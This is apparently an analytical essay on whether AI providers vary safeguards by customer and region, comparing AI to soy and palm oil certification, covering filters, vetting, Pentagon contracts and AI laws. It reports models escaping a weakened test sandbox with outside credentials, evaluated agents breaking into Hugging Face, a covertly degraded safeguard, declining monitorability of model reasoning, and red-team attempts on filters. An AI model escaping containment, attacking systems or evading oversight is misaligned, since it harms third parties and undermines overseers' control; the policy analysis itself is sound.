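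A company that sells every customer the same model gives them all the same good and bad behavior. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Each Mythos model has a public version, Fable, with the same parameters, so Anthropic could hardly have given this improvement to one group of customers and withheld it from the other.

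Providers can also adjust a model's behaviour without any training by placing written instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of each conversation. Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1 with requests that were harmful or broke its rules. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time without a system prompt, and 99.53% with the one Anthropic uses on its own website. With that prompt, it also refused 0.34% of harmless requests, up from none. The grading was strict, and some answers that discouraged drug use were marked down because they included practical details. Businesses that build Claude into their own products don't automatically get the website's system prompt, so two customers can see rather different behaviour from the same model.

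**Filters.** Fable 5.1 has a two-stage filter against misuse in cyberattacks. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether a request is blocked. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. Because the filter is separate from the model, Anthropic can apply different limits to different accounts without retraining.

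The filter can also distinguish between closely related requests. Fable 5.1's filter lets any customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Outside testers found the filter hard to defeat. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that requested 200 pieces of harmful or potentially harmful information and got useful answers to two of the requests. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get past the filter and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, although four sessions produced one with help from a second, weaker model.

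False alarms are the main known drawback. iClarified (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the cyber filters for Fable 5.1 would step in about 60% less often in its programming tool than the previous filters. Help Net Security reports another 60% fall in cyber blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The two figures cover different sets of products, but if they were comparable, blocks would now be at about a sixth of their original level. Ordinary scientific work suffers little. On one test of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

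False alarms also affect whether a company offers one version of its model or two. Each false alarm gives a harmless customer a reason to want the unfiltered version or another company's model. As filters become more accurate, a company loses less by keeping them on for everybody.

Monitoring can find a pattern of misuse over days or weeks, while filters act on each request as it arrives. Monitoring terms already differ among customers of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for such patterns. Some customers have contracts under which Anthropic keeps nothing, and those in its programme for security specialists can keep that exemption with Mythos 5.2 for now. Anthropic plans to run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems.

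Some monitoring works by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and no provider can vary by customer how informative that reasoning is. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its newest major model at the time, OpenAI calls it a core goal to keep this reasoning useful for monitoring. But Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's report on the model records a measurable decline in how well monitors can use it. If training makes the reasoning less informative, monitoring gets worse for every customer who uses the model.

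**Identity checks** are safeguards in their own right, and they also let a provider decide which customers the other safeguards apply to. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a company to need little more than a customer's internet address to know which version to supply. That may be enough to tell Europeans from Americans, but checking whether an applicant really defends a hospital's computers takes much more work for each application. Siegmann and Anderljung allow for this when they say that companies will pay for more accurate checks if mistakes are expensive.

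A provider can block connections from a country at little expense, though some users will disguise their location. It can also quickly withdraw a product it has already released, whereas a soy trader cannot take back beans it sold days earlier. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and access to both stopped on 12 June after a US government export-control order, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

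### One model, two names

The clearest example is Anthropic, which sells one model with two levels of safeguards, under the names Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published on 9 November 2026, calls them "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, but organisations that want Mythos have to apply through a cybersecurity or a life sciences programme, and Anthropic decides whom to admit.

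The filters greatly affect what a customer can do. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, and Claude Opus 5, a strong model in Anthropic's other range, succeeded in 131. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying ability as Mythos 5.1, but its filters responded so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that it did only about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over that older model. This conclusion depends on the tests, and real attackers may ask for things the tests didn't include.

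Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. Buyers of segregated palm oil, by contrast, pay extra for separate tanks. Separation may still cost Anthropic something, because it has to vet applicants, but it doesn't have to pay for a second supply chain.

Under a third arrangement, Anthropic lets large business customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, even if they haven't joined the cybersecurity programme. Anthropic restricts what they can use the model for instead of investigating them.

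When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it included a safeguard that made the model less helpful to people developing advanced AI models, without telling them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a hostile reaction. Such requests now go visibly to an Opus model, and Anthropic has amended its safety report to reflect the change. Being able to change a filter this quickly is useful when the filter goes wrong, but a provider under commercial pressure could relax a good filter just as quickly.

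### GPT-6 Astra and its vetted users

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that such a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

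The public version of GPT-6 Astra helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security but won't create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use the advanced abilities first, then extend access through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

Astra's safeguards come from several rows of the table. OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, along with other protections against misuse. Turning off a filter doesn't undo training, so if OpenAI wants Astra to refuse vetted users less often, it may have to give them a differently trained model.

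OpenAI had already sold a more permissive version of an earlier model, called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Machine Herald (2026) reports that OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable at cyber work than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and that press accounts describe it as less restrictive rather than smarter. It still refused to steal passwords or attack other people's systems for any user. Applicants had to fill in a short form and prove their identity, according to Codersera's *GPT-5.5 Cyber* (2026). Anthropic's November comparison of models includes a score for "GPT-6 Cyber", so OpenAI has apparently continued this approach.

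### The reverse of the commodity pattern

In palm oil and soy, the most demanding buyers get the cleanest goods, and the rest goes to everyone else. With Fable, Mythos and Astra, the company applies the fewest filters to the customers it has checked most closely and the most to anonymous customers.

Palm oil certification and AI misuse filters protect different people. A European food company buys certified palm oil because it or its customers object to how other oil is produced. A filter against cyberattacks mostly protects outsiders from the person using the model, and an honest security company would rather do without it. The provider therefore has to impose the filter, but can relax it for customers it has other reasons to trust. Identity checks are safeguards too, so when the provider relaxes the filter for a vetted customer, it is replacing part of the filter with knowledge of who is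 using the model. Whether that is as safe depends on how good the vetting is and whether someone could steal a trusted customer's access.

AI companies have shown that they can cheaply apply different safeguards to different customers. In these two cases, they have so far used that ability to restrict customers they haven't vetted, but the technology doesn't require this. The controls that turn a filter off for a vetted laboratory could also turn it off for every customer in a country with no AI rules, while cautious buyers elsewhere kept the strict version.

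### Which predictions can we check?

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung couldn't tell whether companies would be able to control a general-purpose model by fine-tuning it and filtering its answers, or would have to train it differently from the start. Fable's example suggests that filters can do a great deal to prevent cyber misuse. If a company could satisfy an EU rule with such filters, it would therefore have little technical reason to apply them everywhere. This supports their reasoning about changes made late in development, but it doesn't test their forecast about the AI Act, because Anthropic separates Fable customers from Mythos customers by vetting them, regardless of whether they are European.

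They also predicted that companies would apply risk management and documentation worldwide, since most of the work comes before the first sale. Anthropic's practice fits this prediction. It uses one compliance framework for both the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI and a Californian law, and it makes its safety reports public. EU rules only partly explain this, because California has its own requirements and Anthropic has its own safety policy.

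The expectation that American rules would have less influence than European ones looks weaker after June 2026. The order that interrupted access to Fable and Mythos was temporary and not a new law, but it affected a leading product within days of its launch.

For medical devices, both analyses expected companies to follow EU rules well beyond Europe. For hiring software, Engler expected this mainly of international platforms, and Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure. The Fable and Astra releases are not evidence for or against these forecasts, which depend on other companies with quite different products.

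### Why filters don't travel with open-weight models

All of these controls work because the customer's request passes through the provider's computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. The developer never sees the requests, so it can't filter them, send them to a weaker model, look for patterns of misuse or check who is asking. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes Fable's safeguards as a layer that Anthropic applies while the model is running, separate from its parameters. Someone who had only the parameters would not have that layer.

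The developer can publish a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it, though a responsible company may well do so. The developer can still choose the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. These safeguards are contained in the parameters, but they may not last, because anyone who has the parameters can alter them.

A developer that publishes a model's parameters also loses the ability to serve customers differently. It could release a strict model and a permissive one, but anyone could download the permissive one. It also cannot correct a mistake as Anthropic did in June, because copies already downloaded will keep working.

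Many businesses pay a hosting company to run open-weight models for them. The host can add filters, monitoring and identity checks, and can vary them by customer, as Anthropic does. A law could require these safeguards of every host that serves European customers. The same model would then have strict safeguards in one market and none in another, without its developer making a second version.

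## Is the AI market already divided by demand for safety?

AI providers can turn a filter off for one customer and leave it on for another, but they have little commercial reason to offer a stricter version unless some buyers or governments insist on one. Many AI buyers ask about safety, but mostly they want to know whether a system will protect their own data and answer correctly. Few seem to ask whether it could help someone else attack a power grid.

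### What buyers ask for

A bank that uses AI to answer customers' letters needs to know that the system won't leak account details or invent an interest rate, because the bank would pay for both mistakes. If the same model helps a criminal write a computer virus, the bank loses nothing unless it is a victim. Its insurer has similar interests, since it covers the bank's liability and not harm caused by the developer's other customers.

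A certificate such as one for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures for dealing with AI risks. A buyer can't learn from it whether a particular model would refuse a dangerous request.

Governments have more reason than banks to care about harm to outsiders. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, introduced a new clause for large language models on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, suppliers must keep government data separate from other customers' data, may not train models on it unless the contract allows this, and must report security incidents within 72 hours. They must also let officials oversee the system and intervene, and keep a record of the steps it takes in multi-stage tasks.

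Such a record could help an agency notice an AI agent doing something nobody asked for, so the clause covers more than data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. Protection against catastrophic misuse would come mainly from this general right to test. An agency that disliked the results could stop using the model, but the supplier could still sell it to everyone else.

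GSA's first draft of its AI contract clause, from March 2026, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of a contract. The law firm Baker Botts concluded that this would override suppliers' safety policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the licence in June. The first draft also protected government data, which shows that a buyer can want strict protection for itself but few limits on what it does to others.

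Mok (2025) writes in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that governments and start-ups increasingly want AI alternatives with stronger commitments to human rights and safety. His only citation for this is a news article headlined "Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use", which is about a buyer who wanted fewer limits.

Company reports offer slightly better evidence. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the EU's AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. This shows that foreign companies are paying attention to the law, but a company can mention a law without changing what it buys or sells.

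### What sellers change for Europe

Technology companies sell different products in Europe, although the best-known cases are about privacy and competition. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) gives several examples. To comply with EU privacy law, Meta created paid versions of Facebook and Instagram without targeted advertising, and didn't introduce them elsewhere. After antitrust action, Microsoft produced versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, but only for the EU. Apple decided not to launch its AI services for EU consumers when it launched them in other places.

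The closest parallel to a refused cargo of soybeans is in Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI's services became unavailable there, while people in other countries kept using them. But unlike the owner of a refused cargo, OpenAI had no leftover goods to sell elsewhere.

The Centre for European Reform argues that companies can't divert digital services to other markets as they can goods. Serving an extra user costs a provider almost nothing, so providers already serve everyone they can reach and can't make up for lost European revenue by selling more elsewhere. Europe is also a large market, providing 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's, according to their annual reports at the time.

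This reasoning fits a social network better than a large AI model, which needs time on expensive chips to answer every request. If a provider that is short of chips leaves Europe, it can use the capacity that would have served Europeans to serve customers in other countries sooner or more cheaply. Leaving would divert computing time to those countries, even though the provider can copy the model without limit.

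The Centre also suggests that a company may accept extra paperwork everywhere, but has good reason to keep a European change within Europe if customers elsewhere would find it annoying. This again suggests that AI safety testing will spread more easily than filters that often block harmless requests.

Keeping two versions apart could be legally difficult, however. According to the Brussels Times article, the AI Act can apply to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output there. Suppose an American company sells a permissive hiring tool only in the United States, and a recruiter in Texas uses it to rank applicants for a job in Munich. The company may have to follow EU rules for a version it never meant to sell in Europe. EU import law for soy is narrower, since it doesn't cover chickens fed on beans from cleared land.

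Fines under the AI Act can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. For a company that earns 22% of its revenue in Europe, that is almost a third of its European revenue for a year. This gives the company a strong reason either to comply or to keep a product that might not comply out of Europe.

American procurement rules, by contrast, give suppliers a slight incentive to keep a separate American version. Under GSA's clause, a supplier must disclose whether anyone has modified or configured its model to meet a foreign government's requirements. A company that adapts its model to EU law and sells that version everywhere may have to disclose this, while one that keeps a separate American version may not. Disclosure doesn't bar a model from federal contracts, but some suppliers may prefer to have nothing to disclose.

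### Who signed Europe's code of practice?

Developers of general-purpose AI models can follow a voluntary EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers what the EU calls systemic risks and applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported a slightly longer early list of about 26 signatories. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba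 aren't on the list either.

Signing the code is a poor basis for dividing the industry into safe and unsafe companies. The AI Act also binds developers that don't sign, and they have to prove in some other way that they comply. Signatories get simpler paperwork and more predictable enforcement, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi adds that they can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company might refuse to sign because it objects to the copyright chapter, and xAI's partial signature suggests that the safety chapter isn't always the hardest to accept.

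A signature also doesn't commit a company to selling the same model everywhere. At least one signatory, Anthropic, has supplied different models outside Europe. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first frontier AI developer to provide custom models for American national security customers. Anthropic made these for buyers with unusual needs, so they are not evidence that it keeps a strict model for Europeans and a looser one for the American public. Its two best-known versions, Fable and Mythos, differ according to how closely it has vetted the customer.

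### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the most prominent buyer to ask for fewer restrictions. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it demanded models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026). Officials had 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

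The strategy also made quick access to new models a main criterion for buying them. Suppliers would have to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for the department. It later told a court that the department began using its Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then demanded in September that it be allowed to use them for any lawful purpose. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

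Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass surveillance on principle and argued that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be essential to national defence.

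The Pentagon argued that a private company shouldn't decide how the military uses what it buys. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that asking to use Claude for all lawful purposes was a "simple, commonsense request" and that no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. The department also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic replied that it didn't want to take part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

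When Anthropic refused to give way, the government cancelled a contract worth up to $200 million. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Defence contractors were to stop doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

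#### What the courts decided

Two courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims. Lin accepted that the Defense Department could choose any supplier, but found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also found that Anthropic had no secret access to models running in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

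In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority didn't question Anthropic's motives, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

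Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law didn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

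If the majority's reading stands, other developers that train firm limits into their models could also lose defence work, even if they disclose those limits to the Pentagon. The safest commercial response would be to keep a second version without the limits for the Pentagon, and the ruling may encourage developers to do that.

#### The Pentagon found other suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to use AI from eight other companies on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reports that the terms allow "any lawful use".

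This looks like reshuffling, except that the buyer objects to restrictions rather than insisting on them. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon turned to companies that accepted broader terms. Brazilian soy producers could each follow a single standard while the sector as a whole operated under two, and the same may now be true of the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

We can't be sure, because a model supplied under a contract that permits every lawful use may still refuse some requests. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained in July that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse. Without the contracts or tests of the models, outsiders can't tell whether the other suppliers removed any safeguards or only agreed not to argue about how the department used their products.

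We also do not know whether Anthropic's refusal prevented anything. If the department had no plans for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, there was nothing to prevent. If it did, it could try to carry them out with another company's model. The refusal would then have an effect only if the other models were too weak for the job or their developers imposed similar limits. The same problem arises when a European plant refuses soy from a farmer whose plans nobody knows.

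Unlike soybeans, however, AI models aren't interchangeable. Lin noted that the government kept discussing possible work with Anthropic on Mythos after blacklisting the company. Buyers can replace a soy farmer who insists on unusual terms with another farmer, but a developer with a clearly better model has more bargaining power, especially with a buyer that wants the newest technology within 30 days, although competitors may soon catch up.

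### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

A buyer that doesn't want a supplier's limits can also run an open-weight model on its own computers. The developer may still write restrictions into the licence, but it can't see whether anyone follows them. One of the Pentagon's eight new suppliers, Reflection, is a start-up that makes open models, according to DW.

Anthropic has also cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. If his figure is right, that is more than the Pentagon contract could have paid. Those companies could turn to Chinese developers, several of which publish their models' parameters.

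Chinese open-weight models are therefore an obvious place to look for a less demanding market in AI. But even if they had weaker safeguards than the leading closed models and were popular in countries with few AI rules, that would not show that demand for safety had divided the market, because buyers might have other reasons for choosing them. A business in Nairobi might choose one because it is cheap to run, and be willing to use a safer model at the same price. A hospital might choose one to keep patients' records on its own computers.

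National politics would also make it harder to tell whether demand for safety divides the market. Mok writes that many countries want their own models, trained on their own languages and cultures, and control over their own data. The American government avoids foreign AI because it fears foreign control. GSA's first draft banned AI components that non-US companies made or controlled, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA later dropped the ban, but suppliers must still use American systems as far as possible.

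Under the final clause's one exception, prime contractors don't have to apply the foreign-control requirements to a model whose developer publishes its code and data as well as its parameters. They do have to apply them if the developer publishes only the parameters. The exception doesn't depend on how well the model resists misuse, so a Chinese open-weight model with excellent safeguards would face the same obstacle as one with none.

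The soy trade has the same difficulty. Thailand's soy came from places where less land had recently been cleared than in the places that supplied Spain, although Thai buyers rarely asked for certified beans. To separate demand for AI safety from the effects of price and nationality, we would need to see whether buyers who ask for safety tests choose differently from other buyers offered the same models at similar prices. Even then, a bank might choose the safer model because it makes fewer mistakes with customers' accounts.

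### Is any of this diversion?

Italy's action against OpenAI comes closest to diversion, but Italy objected to how OpenAI used personal data, and OpenAI's other customers would have had the service anyway. Meta's paid subscriptions and Microsoft's altered versions of Windows are ordinary responses to local law. They show that companies will vary a product by region when it suits them, which makes it more plausible that they would vary safeguards too.

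So far, AI mostly lacks a large group of buyers who refuse, or pay less for, models without protection against catastrophic misuse. The AI Act may create such a market by law, at least for the most advanced models, much as the EU's deforestation law does for soy.

The less demanding side of the AI market is also different, because some buyers object to limits on use. A Chinese soy crusher that doesn't care about forests will still take beans from an old farm if they cost the same, but the Pentagon regards Anthropic's limits as a defect. One of Bradford's conditions for the Brussels Effect is that a firm which follows the strictest rules will usually satisfy everyone else's. That holds reasonably well for safety testing and documentation, but it fails for limits on use when a major customer accepts none beyond the law. A developer that wants to serve both that customer and more cautious ones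 may have to keep two versions, even if doing so is expensive.

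## Would a divided AI market leave total risk unchanged?

Suppose the AI market divides, with cautious buyers using models with strong safeguards and everyone else using models without them. In soy, cautious buyers changed nothing on the farm as long as the supply that already met their standard, S, was at least as large as the amount they wanted, D. The same test suggests, at first, that a divided AI market would leave total risk unchanged.

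Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models have 100 million customers and careful providers have room for 40 million. If 15 million customers start to insist on strong safeguards, careful providers can serve all of them, and no other provider has to change its model. Careful providers can also expand quickly. The supply of compliant soy is limited by this year's harvest, but a careful AI provider can take on customers as fast as it can find chips to serve them. Demand for strong safeguards would therefore be even less likely to exceed what careful providers can supply.

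But unlike a soy trader, an AI provider that loses a customer has no leftover goods to sell elsewhere. Fewer people then use the less careful model, unless its provider fills the spare capacity by cutting prices to attract others. Choosing a careful provider can therefore reduce risk even when D is far below S. How much it reduces risk depends on who would have caused the harm.

### Careful customers and dangerous ones

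The number of AI accidents rises roughly in proportion to use. Suppose a careless provider's AI agent leaks someone's records once per 10,000 tasks, and a careful provider's agent does so once per 100,000. A hospital that moves a million tasks a year from the careless provider to the careful one cuts its expected leaks from 100 a year to 10. If no other customer takes its place at the careless provider, total expected leaks fall by 90 a year. If another hospital moves the same number of tasks the other way, the total stays the same.

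Deliberate misuse works differently, because people who want to misuse a model won't be among the buyers who insist on safeguards. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million customers want help with cyberattacks. Even if strict models grew from 40% of the market to 95%, all 1,000 could still use the other 5%. Misuse would fall only if the remaining models were too weak to help them or cost too much.

The problem is worse for AI misuse than for soy. Many Amazon farmers probably had no buyer within reach outside the Moratorium, but an attacker can sign up with an AI provider on another continent. The share of customers who use safe models is therefore a very poor guide to the total risk of misuse.

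The victims of AI misuse may also live in the market with stricter rules. If Europe requires strong safeguards and America doesn't, someone in Chicago could use a version with weaker safeguards to attack a hospital in Lyon. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens therefore has a reason to care which safeguards apply abroad. By contrast, clearing land for soy mostly harms the region that loses the forest, though some of the damage, such as the effect on the climate, reaches everyone.

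### Harm before a sale

AI can also harm people before any customer uses it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Buyers could not have prevented it by insisting on the strictest filters in the finished product. They could have helped only by asking how OpenAI contained its models during tests and buying elsewhere if they disliked the answer.

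Deforestation also happens in production, so a soy certificate has to cover the field where the soy was grown as well as the soy itself. But deforestation-free soy comes from different fields than soy linked to deforestation, whereas a developer's strict and loose versions of one model come from the same training and tests. A customer who pays extra for the strict version therefore supports the same development work as one who buys the loose version. To reduce the risk from that work, buyers have to choose between developers, and they need to know how each one behaves before it has a product to sell.

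### A safeguard can be copied

Costs give more reason for hope, because a developer can invent a safeguard once and reuse it. A filter might cost $50 million to develop and 10 cents a year for each customer. If only a million cautious customers used it, it would cost $50.10 each in the first year. Extending it to the other 99 million would then cost $9.9 million. Bringing another 99 million tonnes of soy up to standard would cost almost $2 billion, at the $20 a tonne used in an earlier example.

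A cautious minority can therefore pay for a safeguard that everyone else later gets almost free. The threshold test leaves this out because it measures only how much existing supply has to convert. Other companies can also benefit if the inventor publishes its method or its engineers take the idea to their next job.

Other governments may also adopt rules like the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a government has more reason to do so if companies already sell EU-compliant AI in its country, since the rules would add less to those companies' costs. This was a 2022 forecast about the proposed AI Act, and it applies only to safeguards that companies extend abroad.

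Being able to copy a safeguard cheaply doesn't give a company a reason to use it. A provider whose filter annoys customers loses sales, even if a competitor gave it the code for free.

### A few developers, for a few months

Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so a rule that bound all of them would cover nearly the whole supply of the newest AI capabilities. Such a rule would be more like the Soy Moratorium than palm oil certification. But Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models catch up with the leading ones within months.

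Suppose the gap is six months. If a leading developer releases a model in January that can find serious software flaws, attackers face its filters until July, when they can download a similar model and run it without filters. The delay created by the rule could help a lot if hospitals and power companies use the time to repair their systems, and very little otherwise.

The number of leading developers may also grow. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, doubts that a few giants will dominate AI as they dominate most of the internet economy. But Siegmann and Anderljung list the strong position of multinational companies among their reasons to expect EU rules to spread. If Crum is right, any agreement among developers will need more and more members to keep covering the same share of the market.

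### Which rules follow the developer?

AI laws, like the rules for soy, can apply to the product sold or to the whole company.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks from its development, sale and use, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties apply once the developer puts the model on the EU market. If the developer sells the same model in America, the testing and any safer training carry over, but the developer may be able to leave the filters off. A strict regulator could object that an American customer can still harm Europeans with the unfiltered model.

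The Act is unclear about models that a company uses only internally. Its preamble exempts some of them, but also states that models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations. Crum also finds the Act very procedural, which leaves developers a lot of room to decide what is safe enough.

Illinois regulates the developer more directly. Its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that goes further than California's and New York's by requiring annual independent audits, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check that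 they do.

The plan has to cover a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of any assessments of that risk, normally every three months. None of these duties depends on who buys the model. A company could in theory avoid the law by staying out of Illinois, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York use the same basic template. An audit of a company's internal controls is also hard to confine to one state's customers.

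However, each company writes its own plan. A company could state in its plan that customers in some countries get no misuse filter, follow the plan and pass the audit. Having to publish this approach might embarrass the company, but the law doesn't require equal safeguards for everyone. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it would do little about a version with weaker safeguards made for the Pentagon.

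The law also defines catastrophe narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test and caused much less harm than that, its developer would probably have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, only 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue even for a company at the revenue threshold.

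California has considered certification as well. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, also from 2025, would make AI auditors register with the state. Certification under SB 813 would be voluntary, so it would apply to models sold elsewhere or used internally only if developers submitted them and the certifier's standard covered those uses.

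As written, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the widest reach. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promised outside audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board. These promises cover internal tests and make no exception for products sold abroad.

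But the accord is voluntary, and the president called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. No Chinese developer signed it.

| Rule | Does it cover models sold elsewhere? | Does it cover models used only internally? |
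|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Only if the same model is also on the EU market | Unclear |
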